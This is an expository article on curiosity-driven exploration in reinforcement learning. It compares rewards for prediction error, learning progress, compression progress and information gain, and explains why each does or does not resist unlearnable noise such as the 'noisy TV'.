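# Why learning-progress signals ignore unlearnable noise, and where that argument fails

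## Prediction error, learning progress and irreducible noise

Curiosity is the tendency to explore in order to find things out, without an external reward such as food, money or a score. Psychologists took it seriously because animals kept showing it. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes hungry rats that, under certain conditions, preferred exploring an unfamiliar space to eating, and monkeys that pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Engineers became interested because of a practical problem. A program that learns a video game by trial and error may act for thousands of steps before it scores its first point. Until then it can't learn anything from the score, so it needs some other basis for choosing which unexplored place to try.

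Many computational theories of curiosity reward an agent based on how its predictions compare with what happens. One proposal rewards the agent for being wrong, on the ground that errors mark the places where it has something to learn. Another rewards it for becoming less wrong. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both in 1991, and according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the second was a response to a defect in the first. The defect is that an agent rewarded for being wrong has no reason to leave a source of random outcomes that nobody can predict.

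### Error that shrinks and error that stays

A prediction error measures how far an outcome fell from the agent's prediction, and a loss function turns that distance into a number. Squared error is the square of the difference between the two. Log loss suits predictions expressed as probabilities. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the outcome that occurred, so it is large for a confident mistake and close to zero for a confident correct prediction. Many papers call log loss "surprisal".

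A predictor that gives a fair coin a 90% chance of landing heads loses 1.74 bits per toss on average, using logarithms to base 2. As it learns from more tosses, its estimate moves towards even odds and its average loss falls towards 1 bit, the minimum for a fair coin even when the predictor has the exact odds. This 1 bit is irreducible noise, which technical papers usually call aleatoric uncertainty. The 0.74 bits above it are reducible error, which more data or a better model would remove. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, gives the general form of reducible error as the average loss of the agent's current model (the cross-entropy) minus the loss that a perfect model would still have (the entropy). This difference goes to zero once the model is right, however unpredictable the outcomes are.

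The agent cannot do this subtraction because it sees only the total. A high total can also have causes other than these two. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four: too few similar examples so far, outcomes that really are random, a model that lacks necessary information or is too simple for the job, and training that fails to find the best version of the model. Only the first makes high error a good reason to collect more data.

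The last two causes blur the line between noise and ignorance. A computer's pseudo-random number generator follows a fixed rule, but a predictor that cannot represent the rule will never do better than chance on it. Such a source is unlearnable for that learner, whether or not it is truly random, though a better model, another sense or more time might make it learnable. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) defines the noise floor relative to the learner, as the error that a given model would still make at the end of its training, so in practice the floor includes whatever that model can never learn.

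Learning progress is the fall in prediction error over time: error then, minus error now. On an activity with successes and failures, a rise in the success rate serves the same purpose. The predictor in the coin example makes 0.74 bits of progress in all, most of it early, and after that the coin has nothing more to give. Bhaskara and Wang write the finest-grained version of the quantity as

progress = e(x; θ_t) − e(x; θ_{t+1})

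where x is one observed event, e is the error on it, θ_t is the model before it trains on x and θ_{t+1} is the model afterwards. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, give the same difference in log loss. A coarser version averages the error over a window of recent trials and subtracts it from the average over an earlier window. In each case the hope is that irreducible noise, which enters both terms equally, cancels.

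### The learner and the chooser

These numbers usually affect what an agent does through reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent adjusts its actions to collect more reward over the long run. Barto stresses that the reward signal may come from inside the animal or robot. In his account, a component called the critic converts events into a number, and the learning algorithm works the same way whether that number stands for food, points or surprise. A designer can therefore build a critic that rewards prediction error or one that rewards learning progress. If the agent also has an outside task, designers commonly add the task's reward to the internal one. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total as r = r_e + β·r_i, where r_e is the task's reward, r_i the internal reward and β a weight.

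Such an agent has two parts. The learner predicts outcomes and improves with data, while the chooser decides what to do next by seeking reward. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with a similar division, in which one subsystem generates a curiosity reward and another picks actions to collect it. When there are only a few activities, the chooser can be very simple. It keeps a running average of the recent reward from each activity, usually picks the activity with the highest average, and occasionally tries the others in case they have changed.

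Barto warns against confusing learning from surprise with being motivated by it. This division helps to distinguish the two. Every error-correcting algorithm learns from surprise, in the sense that mistakes drive its adjustments. Motivation by surprise is a property of the chooser, and an agent can learn from surprise without being motivated by it.

When the reward is prediction error, the learner and the chooser work against each other. The learner reduces error wherever the agent goes, and the chooser then moves the agent to where error is still high. In orderly environments this produces good exploration. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on prediction error alone, without showing them the score, in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games. With one way of encoding the screen, the agents collected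 more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. But the agent keeps moving on only if the learner can eventually reduce the error at each place, and the learner cannot reduce error that comes from irreducible noise.

### The noisy-TV problem

If the agent's world contains a television showing white noise, each picture is unrelated to the last, so the learner's prediction error stays high permanently and a chooser rewarded for error keeps watching. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues point out in the paper on random network distillation that a coin flip would attract the agent in the same way. The problem lies in the chooser's reward, since the learner already knows all it can about the screen. Elmoznino and colleagues prove a precise form of this point for an ideal Bayesian learner. Its expected log loss on the next observation equals the information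 the observation carries about how the world works, plus the entropy the outcome would still have if the learner knew how the world works. Only the first term shrinks as the agent learns.

An agent rewarded for prediction error may not get stuck on noise immediately. At first, a rich and unfamiliar world can easily produce more error than a slightly noisy screen, so the agent will explore that world. But as it learns to predict everything else, the error elsewhere falls towards zero, and eventually even a faint source of noise gives the most reward.

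Hou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise. State noise is present whatever the agent does, like a television left on. Action-triggered noise occurs when the agent does something, such as pressing a button on a remote control. Pathak and colleagues found a fairly simple defence against the first kind. In their example, an agent watching leaves move in a breeze can never predict where each leaf will go, and the leaves don't affect it. They therefore measured prediction error only on features of the scene that help infer which action the agent has just taken. When they replaced 40% of the agent's view in a 3D maze with white noise, the agent with this filter still achieved a perfect score at finding its goal, while one that predicted raw pixels did far worse than it had without the noise.

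The filter does not protect against noise that the agent triggers itself, because that noise reveals which action the agent took. Burda and colleagues tested this in their large-scale study by putting a television in a nine-room maze with a reward at the far end. They gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

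*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) reports the same behaviour in mazes with no television added. The standard set of actions included firing a weapon, and an agent with the prediction-error reward of Pathak and colleagues learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the picture in ways it could not predict. When the researchers removed all outside reward and scored agents by how much of the maze they covered, this agent scored 72, against 191 for the same algorithm without curiosity. Removing the weapon hardly helped (87 against 217). The researchers suspect that the agent then stayed near walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes the view the most.

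Bhaskara and Wang compared an error reward with a one-step progress reward in a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The patterns are fixed in half of the grid and redrawn at random on every visit in the other half. After 35,000 steps, they measured the learner's error on the unchanging cells only. The agent with the error reward had spent nearly all its time among the random cells and finished at 7.11, about the same as guessing grey for every pixel (7.07). The agent with the progress reward finished at 2.94, but an agent that wandered at random did better, at 2.35.

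The grid has no walls, which favours random wandering, and Bhaskara and Wang attribute the progress reward's weak performance to having to measure progress from a single noisy sample at a time. Their own method, which learns an estimate of the noise floor and subtracts it from the current error, reached 1.86. The result shows that an agent with a progress reward can still explore worse than one with no curiosity, but for these reasons it does not count against the idea of learning progress.

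### Four activities

The comparison is easier to follow in a much smaller world, where an agent chooses one of four activities at each moment and makes a prediction that is either right or wrong.

The agent has already mastered the first activity, in which it presses a switch and correctly predicts every time that a light will come on. In the second, it learns at a steady pace to sort shapes into two classes by a rule it does not know at the start. Its error rate begins at chance, 0.5, and falls by 0.1 with every hundred attempts. In the third, the agent predicts the next toss of a fair coin. In the fourth, it tries to open a combination lock that has one fixed code and a great many possible ones. Each attempt counts as a prediction that the dialled code is correct, so each failure to open the lock is an error.

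Experimenters use similar designs. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026), an agent with no outside reward divides its effort among groups of tasks whose labels contain 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% irreducible noise, so the experimenters can see directly what each reward signal favours. The lock also has real counterparts. The game-playing agent of Pathak and colleagues got no further than a pit 38% of the way through the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* Clearing the pit takes a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and if the agent misses the sequence, it falls in and dies.

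The table gives the agent's average error rate on each activity over its first two hundred attempts, and the resulting rewards. The error reward is the latest error rate. The progress reward is the drop in error rate from the first hundred attempts to the second.

| Activity | Error, attempts 1–100 | Error, attempts 101–200 | Error reward | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
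| Learnable | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lock | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The error reward ranks the lock first and the coin second, ahead of sorting, the one task on which the agent is visibly improving. This gets worse with time, because once the agent has learned the sorting rule and found the code by chance, both errors drop to zero and only the coin still gives any reward.

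The progress reward ranks the learnable task first, as its advocates intend. The other three tasks all score zero, for different reasons. The agent has already learned the switch, and it can never learn to predict the coin. It is making progress on the lock, since each failure leaves one fewer code to try, but its error rate does not reflect this until the lock opens.

The progress reward produces this ranking, with the coin tied for last, under very favorable conditions. The error rates are exact long-run averages, the borders between the four activities are clear, performance on the learnable task improves steadily, and the rules never change. A real agent has to estimate its error from a limited number of noisy attempts. It may have to decide for itself what counts as one activity, and it may meet tasks where improvement comes late or the rules change partway through. Under what conditions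 does the progress reward still rank the coin last and the learnable task first?

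## The case that progress rewards lose interest in noise

The argument for rewarding progress is strongest when a source's probabilities never change and the agent knows its own error exactly. The argument began as a fix for rewarding prediction error, which makes sense only if a learner improves wherever its errors are large. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) looks back on his first curious agent and calls that assumption optimistic.

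Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, argues that rewarding improvement is more efficient than rewarding error. A program that explores its world at random wastes time on things it already predicts well, and rewarding error prevents that. The program also wastes time where more training would not help, and the reward has to depend on improvement to avoid this.

### The 1991 system

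The system consists of four neural networks. The world model takes the current state and an action and predicts how the environment will react. A confidence network takes the same input and predicts how large the world model's error will be. A controller chooses the actions, and an evaluation network estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state.

At each step the controller picks an action, occasionally at random, and the environment reacts. The world model trains on the reaction, and the confidence network trains on the size of the world model's error. The reward is the confidence network's error estimate before this training minus its estimate for the same situation afterwards, so it is positive when the expected error falls and negative when it rises. The evaluation network learns from these rewards by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and the controller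 learns to take the action with the evaluation network's highest estimate.

The confidence network is there because a single outcome is poor evidence of progress. One lucky guess about a noisy reaction makes the latest error small, but a network that learns slowly barely changes its estimate in response, and the estimate settles near the average error for that situation. After that, the small rises and falls in the estimate cancel out, and so do the rewards.

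Schmidhuber also described a variant that replaces the confidence network with one that predicts how much training will change the world model's output. The reward is the absolute size of the predicted change. Random outcomes push the world model's output up at some times and down at others, so the average change is close to zero and the network learns to predict almost no change. This works only because the network averages the changes before the agent takes the absolute size. If the agent took the absolute size of each change first, noise would keep producing reward as long as the world model kept adjusting to it.

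In the experiment, an agent moved around a two-dimensional world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. Schmidhuber measured the world model's squared error on the deterministic reactions only, and it fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. He reports that the agent soon found the states where the model could still improve and concentrated on them. Because the comparison was with random search, the experiment shows that directed exploration helped, but not how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement instead of error.

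### From prediction to compression

*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) generalizes the idea. The agent records everything it observes and looks for shorter ways to encode that record, and its reward is the number of bits each improvement saves. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an event to which the predictor gave probability p. This is the event's log loss, so a better predictor produces a shorter record. For example, Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that makes it possible to store observations of falling apples in far fewer bits.

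On this account, an agent in a dark room and an agent facing a screen of white noise both stop receiving reward, because neither can compress its observations any further. The dark room soon becomes completely predictable, and no method can compress the white noise.

If the agent scores a model only by how well it reproduces past observations, a model that stores every coin toss gets a perfect score. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, avoids this by adding the model's length to the score. Storing a thousand fair tosses takes about a thousand bits, the same as writing them out, so memorising noise saves no bits.

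Schmidhuber also insists that the agent test the old and new models on the same data, the whole history so far, because otherwise a change in the score might come from the data instead of the model. These tests take more computation as the history grows. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006), he acknowledges that none of his earlier systems had run them, and that their simplified measures ignored potentially misleading effects of changing the model while it was in use.

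In an example from the 2010 paper, every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains a white-noise generator. Only opening red boxes produces progress, so the chooser learns to predict progress from red boxes it has not yet opened, and to open one of those next.

### Why irreducible noise cancels

Suppose a source produces each outcome x with a fixed probability q(x), and the learner gives x the probability p(x). The learner's expected log loss is

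L(p) = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q), the entropy of the source, is the irreducible noise. D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the reducible error. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same.

Training changes the learner's predictions from p₀ to p₁, while the source stays as it was. The progress is

L(p₀) − L(p₁) = D(q‖p₀) − D(q‖p₁)

The entropy appears in both losses, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A source with a billion equally likely outcomes has about thirty times the entropy of a fair coin, but a learner that already knows the odds of both can get no progress reward from either.

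Over many rounds of training, the loss after one round is the loss before the next. When the agent adds up its rewards, every intermediate loss therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the first and last remain:

total reward = D(q‖p₀) − D(q‖p_T) ≤ D(q‖p₀)

So the agent's total reward from a fixed source cannot exceed the learner's initial excess loss. For the coin predictor described earlier, this limit is its 0.74 bits of reducible error, however many tosses the agent watches. An agent rewarded for log loss would collect about a million bits from a million tosses.

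The total reward is capped at the initial loss minus the entropy only if the agent counts setbacks as negative rewards. Otherwise it could be rewarded repeatedly for the same improvement by forgetting and relearning. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, leaves the cap unchanged, because the discounted total equals the initial loss minus a weighted average of the later losses, none of which can be lower than the entropy. Squared error behaves like log loss because its expected value is the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance between their true mean and the learner's prediction, and the variance cancels when the agent subtracts one expected error from another.

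Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove the same ceiling and check the core of the proof by computer in Lean. "Goodhart-resistant" means that an agent cannot keep collecting the reward without making the improvement the reward is meant to measure. Their result requires a sealed audit, a fixed set of test cases that the agent neither chooses nor trains on. If the set is finite, then however long the agent runs, its total reward exceeds the true improvement by at most twice the largest gap between a model's loss on the set and on the full distribution.

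They also tested the reward on 24 families of learnable grid puzzles and eight families of random ones. A scheduler divided the training among the families according to the reward each had produced. The random families received 50.4% of the training when the reward was prediction error, 21.9% when it was progress on the audit, and 25% under an even split. Accuracy on the learnable puzzles was 0.338 with the error reward, 0.376 with the even split, 0.387 with the progress reward and 0.391 when the scheduler used only the learnable families. With the progress reward, the scheduler did not favor the random families, but it gave them only slightly less training than an even split would. Part of the reason may be that it always reserves some training for every family.

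### What noise earns at first

The maximum total reward from a new random source is above zero, because the learner usually doesn't know the source's odds at first. Finding them out reduces the loss, and a progress reward correctly counts this as learning. The practical question is how long the reward takes to become negligible.

Suppose the source has K possible outcomes and the learner estimates their probabilities from how often each has occurred in n observations, with n much larger than K. Its expected excess loss is then about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. (A nat is the unit of log loss when one uses natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) One more observation reduces the excess by

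(K − 1)/(2n) − (K − 1)/(2(n + 1)) ≈ (K − 1)/(2n²)

For a coin, K is 2, and the expected progress per toss is 0.005 nats after 10 tosses and 0.00005 after 100. Ten times as many tosses make the reward a hundred times smaller. Entropy makes no difference here, so after many tosses a biased coin gives the learner about the same reward as a fair one, even though it is easier to predict.

The reward falls more slowly when a source has more outcomes. A source with 50 outcomes still gives about 0.0001 nats per observation after 500 observations, a level that a coin reaches after about 71 tosses. A source with K outcomes needs √(K − 1) times as many observations as a coin to fall to the same reward, or seven times as many for 50 outcomes. A better learner can't remove this dependence entirely. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025)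 proves that, for any estimation method, there is a source with K outcomes for which the excess loss after n observations is at least of order K/n with probability at least one half.

Whether this start-up reward matters depends on what else the agent could be doing. In the sorting task among the four activities above, the learner's log loss falls by about 0.0004 nats per attempt if its stated probabilities match its error rates. The coin gives more reward than that for its first 35 tosses and less afterward. A screen of 200 independent black or white pixels gives 200 times the coin's reward, so it takes about 500 viewings to fall below the sorting task. If the learner treats every new screen as a new source, the start-up period begins again each time.

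These figures are averages, calculated as if the agent knew its exact expected loss. An agent estimating its loss from a few dozen outcomes could not detect differences this small.

### Scoring an outcome after training on it

The cancellation argument is about the learner's error on new outcomes from the source. The one-step reward that Bhaskara and Wang tested instead compares the learner's error on an outcome before and after training on that same outcome. Learners nearly always do better on an example they have just trained on, even when the example is pure noise.

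If a learner has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses and the next toss is heads, its estimate for heads rises from 0.500 to about 0.505, and its log loss on that toss falls by about 0.01 nats. Tails would reduce the loss by the same amount. The agent therefore receives a reward of about 0.01 nats either way, about 200 times the true expected progress of 0.00005 nats. For this learner, the reward for a coin after n tosses shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/n², so the total reward no longer has a ceiling.

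A learner that never stops adjusting does even worse. Suppose it predicts a random number by keeping a running average and moves that average a tenth of the way towards each new value. Each update shrinks the average's distance from the new value by a tenth, which cuts the squared error on that value by 19%, however long training continues. The progress reward is therefore always about a fifth of the squared error, so it attracts the learner to noise just as an error reward would.

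Mittal and Gupta ran into a similar problem. Progress scored on the data the agent had selected for training was about forty times larger than progress on the sealed audit.

Bhaskara and Wang assume that one training step on a purely random event leaves the expected error unchanged. That holds for new outcomes once the learner has settled, but in the two examples above it is false for the outcome the learner has just trained on. This bias may be one reason why their one-step progress agent explored worse than random wandering. It can't fully explain the result, because that agent did far better than the one with the error reward, whereas a pure running-average learner would have made the two nearly the same.

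Their reward, the current error minus an estimated noise floor, avoids the comparison with the freshly trained learner. They derive it by summing the improvement on everything the agent has visited over the whole run, so that the intermediate errors cancel. A separate network estimates the floor from the errors that remain after each training step, which is easier than learning to predict the events themselves. On the random half of the grid, its estimate came within 5% of the true noise floor by step 400 of 35,000. Over the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 70.9% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for random wandering and 95.3% for an agent that knew the noise floor from the start.

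### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues built the most direct modern implementation of the 1991 idea and called it Learning Progress Monitoring, or LPM. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. A second network, the error model, predicts how large the error of the previous version of the dynamics model would be in that situation. The reward is

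r = (predicted error of the previous version) − (actual error of the current version)

where each error is the logarithm of the mean squared error. Both networks update at regular intervals, and the agent stores recent errors to train the error model. Until that store is full, the reward is zero.

LPM scores each observation before the dynamics model trains on it, so the reward avoids the bias described above. The error model replaces one of the two errors being compared with an average, but the other is still a single error, so the reward for noise fluctuates around zero from step to step.

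The logarithm makes the reward depend on the ratio of the two errors, so noise no longer cancels by subtraction. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the reducible part of the squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the total falls from 1.5 to 1.1 and the reward is about 0.31. With a noise variance of 10, the same learning takes the total from 10.5 to 10.1 and gives a reward of about 0.04. The reward still fades on pure noise, but it is also much weaker for learnable patterns with a lot of noise around them.

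#### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues offer a theorem to connect this reward with information gain, the amount by which data change a learner's beliefs. They measure it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the beliefs after seeing the data (the posterior) from the beliefs before (the prior). Under an assumption about how the likelihood of the data depends on the squared error, they prove that

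r ≥ (information gain)/c

where c is a positive constant. They also prove that the reward is zero when the information gain is exactly zero, and, under a further condition, the reverse. They conclude that the reward is a monotone indicator of information gain.

The argument about noise needs an upper bound on the reward, because it must show that the reward is small when the learner gains little information, as it does from noise. This inequality gives only a lower bound. A large information gain therefore guarantees a large reward, but a tiny gain is compatible with a reward of any size. The bound also does not establish that the reward rises whenever information gain rises. The result for exactly zero information gain helps very little, since a finite run of random outcomes nearly always shifts the learner's beliefs slightly.

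Keeping the terms that the proof drops shows how wide the gap can be. The reward satisfies

c·r = information gain + D(prior‖posterior) + fit gap

where the fit gap is the difference between the log-likelihood of the data under the chosen model and its average under the posterior. Suppose a learner is 99% confident in one hypothesis and gives 1% to another, and it then sees a thousand observations, each of which the second hypothesis makes less likely by a factor of e. The learner discards the second hypothesis. Since it had hardly believed it, the information gain is only about 0.01 nats. But c·r is about 10, because the prior average includes that hypothesis's enormous loss, and 1% of a thousand nats is 10. The reward is about a thousand times the minimum that the theorem guarantees.

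The theorem also differs from the algorithm in that it uses the new model's error on the data it has just fitted, whereas LPM uses the error on an observation that the model has not yet used. A second theorem is meant to show that the error model is necessary because, without its averaging, the reward can be negative even when the learner has gained information. Its proof needs a model that fits the data better than the updated one. But Hou and colleagues say that in practice they take the updated model to be the best fit, or close to it, and if it is the best fit, no such model exists.

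The cancellation argument supports LPM better than either theorem does. Once the dynamics model stops changing its predictions for a random source, its previous and current versions have the same expected error on that source, so the expected reward is zero.

#### What the experiments show

The first experiment tests this with images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always leads to the same image again, while an image of a 1 leads to a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A rival method, which estimates the amount of noise and subtracts it from the error, took about 400 steps, and for part of that time it gave the two transitions different rewards. A third method, which rewards observations unlike those the agent has recently seen, kept giving the random transition a higher reward. The experiment tracked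 only the rewards, without an agent choosing where to go.

Hou and colleagues also let agents choose their own actions in a simulated three-room maze, with no reward except the internal one, and counted how many of its 2,176 positions each agent visited. With a wall of flickering random pixels in the middle room, LPM visited the most positions, 1,434. It also came first, with 1,340, when agents saw a random photograph whenever they stood idle. Without noise, the method that rewards unfamiliar observations came first with 1,276, and LPM was a few positions behind.

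LPM had the highest score in four of six Atari comparisons, which covered three games with and without the random photographs. Its score fell by 3.9% under noise in *Space Invaders* and by 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and barely changed in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The strongest rival on ordinary *Space Invaders* lost its entire score once the photographs were added. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most agents with internal rewards score nothing, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation, which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. LPM's reward declined as the agent exhausted the rooms it knew, then jumped when it entered a new region.

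The clearest measure of how much noise hurts exploration comes from *Mountain Car*, where an agent drives a car with a weak engine in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and measured the share that each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra control that freezes the car and returns a random observation.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative fall |
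|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Unfamiliar observations (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Difference between successive states (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Error on action-related features (IDF) | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

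LPM's exploration fell the least when noise was available, as the theory predicts. Its six-point lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is less certain, because LPM's results had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points across only five runs. In the version without noise, four of the six rivals explored more than LPM, three of them by more than twelve percentage points.

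## The case for measuring what the learner has learned instead of its errors

All the progress rewards described so far infer learning from a fall in error. A rival view is that the reward should track change in the learner itself. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi call the loss an indirect view of what a model has learned. During training, a network's error can stay flat for a long time and then drop abruptly, or rise for a while before performance improves. A reward for falling error would be zero during the flat period and negative during the rise, even if the network was learning throughout.

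To reward the change itself, a designer has to decide which part of the learner to measure. Some learners keep explicit probabilities for different hypotheses about the world, and these change as evidence comes in. A neural network doesn't keep such probabilities, but training changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

### Information gain

A learner with explicit beliefs revises them by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of each hypothesis that predicted the latest observation better than average. Information gain, described earlier as the divergence of the new beliefs from the old, has the formula

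information gain = Σ w′(h) · log [w′(h) / w(h)]

where w(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the observation, w′(h) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all hypotheses.

Suppose a learner thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If the first toss is heads, the probability of "two-headed" rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the information gain is 0.08 bits. If it is tails, the learner rules out "two-headed" and gains a full bit. The learner initially gives heads a probability of 3/4, so its expected gain from the first toss is 0.31 bits. Once tails has come up, the learner is certain that the coin is fair and no later toss can change its beliefs, so its information gain is zero even though its log loss stays at 1 bit per toss.

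*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses the fact that the expected information gain equals the expected fall in the entropy of the learner's beliefs. This explains why the reward has to fade on noise. The entropy of a finite set of hypotheses cannot go below zero, so if the true one is in the set, the total gain cannot, on average, exceed the entropy the learner started with, which is 1 bit for the two hypotheses about the coin.

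If the coin could have any odds, the total information gain has no fixed ceiling, but it grows very slowly. A learner that starts with all odds equally likely gains about nine bits on average from a million tosses. After n tosses, the expected information gain from one more is about 1/(2n) nats, compared with about 1/(2n²) for learning progress, so after 100 tosses it is about a hundred times larger. This follows from an identity that Elmoznino and colleagues proved, which shows that an ideal Bayesian learner's expected information gain equals all its remaining reducible error. Learning progress is only the part of that error that one more observation removes. Both signals fade on a coin, but information gain fades more slowly and so keeps the agent there longer.

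### Knowledge-seeking agents

The difference between an unlikely observation and an informative one became clear in work on idealised agents. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely, with no teacher. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out how such agents work. The agent predicts each observation e by averaging its hypotheses:

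ξ(e) = Σ w(h) · h(e)

where h(e) is the probability that hypothesis h gives to e. One version of the agent receives −log ξ(e) as its reward, so it seeks observations that it considers improbable.

This works when the world is deterministic. Each hypothesis then gives every observation a probability of 0 or 1, so an observation can seem improbable only because the agent does not know which hypothesis is right. In a noisy world, the hypotheses contain probabilities such as 1/2, so the reward, which is the agent's own log loss, mixes ignorance with randomness and does not fade on noise. In the coin example, it starts at 0.81 bits per toss, rises to 1 bit after the first tails, and stays there although the agent has nothing left to learn.

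In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview published by the AI research institute MIRI, Orseau acknowledges that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter corrected this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) by rewarding the agent only for information gain, and they show that the new agent does not treat noise as information. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two definitions are equivalent when every hypothesis is deterministic, but the older agent gets distracted when some are stochastic.

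The new agent also avoids traps it could not escape. In the interview, Orseau says an agent that wants to predict everything correctly might enter a place where it always observes the same thing. A knowledge-seeking agent gives such a place no value because it would learn nothing there. He adds that an agent cannot fake knowledge by manipulating its surroundings, because it already knows whatever it puts there.

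Aslanides and colleagues tested these agents in a simulated maze on a 10 × 10 grid, where one tile gave a reward on a random 75% of visits. In one condition the agent already knew the layout and was unsure only where the reward tile was. Once it found the tile, it had nothing left to learn, and the only randomness left was whether the tile gave a reward. The agents that sought improbable observations stayed at the tile. The agent that sought information gain began to wander at random, and explored slightly more of the maze as a result.

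In the other condition, the agents also had to learn the layout and the payout odds. All of them explored more, and the information-gain agent beat the others by a wide margin. In one run it found the paying tile early but ignored it, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440. The advantage of information gain therefore depended heavily on how much the agent's hypotheses left uncertain.

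### What happens when some rooms are random

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared information gain with other rewards in a wider range of simulated worlds. Most had 100 states, arranged as rooms joined by corridors. In a "stochastic" room, every action took the agent to a random neighbouring state. The agents began with no knowledge, counted where each action led, and planned using the probabilities they estimated from those counts.

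An agent rewarded for surprise received the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the move that occurred. An agent rewarded for information gain received the divergence between its predictions for that action before and after the move. This version of information gain measures change in the predictions rather than in the beliefs behind them. For a coin flipped n times, it falls as 1/(2n²), the same rate as learning progress. A novelty reward was higher for states the agent had visited less often.

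Along the path of an agent moving at random, the rewards for surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87 during learning, and at first agents with either reward discovered new states quickly. But over 10,000 steps in worlds with several kinds of room, the surprise-seeking agents came to spend much of their time in the stochastic room, while the information gain of the other agents approached zero.

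With no reward left, the information-gain agents began to move at random, like the wandering agent in the maze. But some worlds contained a "sink" room that was easy to enter and hard to leave, and agents that moved at random from the start spent most of their time there. When a signal fades to zero, noise no longer attracts the agent, but the agent also gets no reward for going elsewhere.

Gruaz and colleagues found that, across 135 classes of worlds, information gain was the best single reward for discovering all the states and learning the transition probabilities, and novelty was best for visiting all states equally often. An equal mixture came close to the best result on all three measures. They did not test a reward for falling error, so their results do not show whether information gain beats learning progress. They also gave every agent perfect memory and a model able to represent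 the true probabilities, which favours a reward that depends on accurate beliefs.

### From beliefs to the parameters of a network

For a neural network that predicts camera images, one can in principle treat every possible setting of the parameters as a hypothesis, but exact Bayesian updating then usually takes far too much computation. Houthooft and colleagues approximate it by giving each parameter a mean and a variance, and reward the agent for the divergence between these distributions before and after an update. On simulated control tasks with rare rewards, which test exploration but not resistance to noise, their agents did much better than agents exploring at random.

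Under this approximation, each parameter's mean contributes to the reward for a small update in proportion to the squared gradient times the parameter's variance. The gradient measures how much the loss on one example would change if the parameter changed slightly. Random outcomes keep producing large gradients however long training lasts, so the reward for noise fades only if the variances shrink, as they should when the network becomes more certain.

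Houthooft and colleagues also divide the reward by a typical recent value, so if the reward shrinks everywhere at once, it does not shrink after the division. Blad and colleagues rescale rewards in their image experiments too, but freeze the divisor after the first tenth of training to avoid this.

Houthooft and colleagues relate their reward, the divergence of the agent's new beliefs from its old ones, to Schmidhuber's compression progress. If the approximate beliefs match the exact ones, the reduction in the length of the agent's compressed record equals the reverse divergence, of the old beliefs from the new. The two divergences are nearly equal when the beliefs change little, and using one instead of the other made no significant difference in the experiments.

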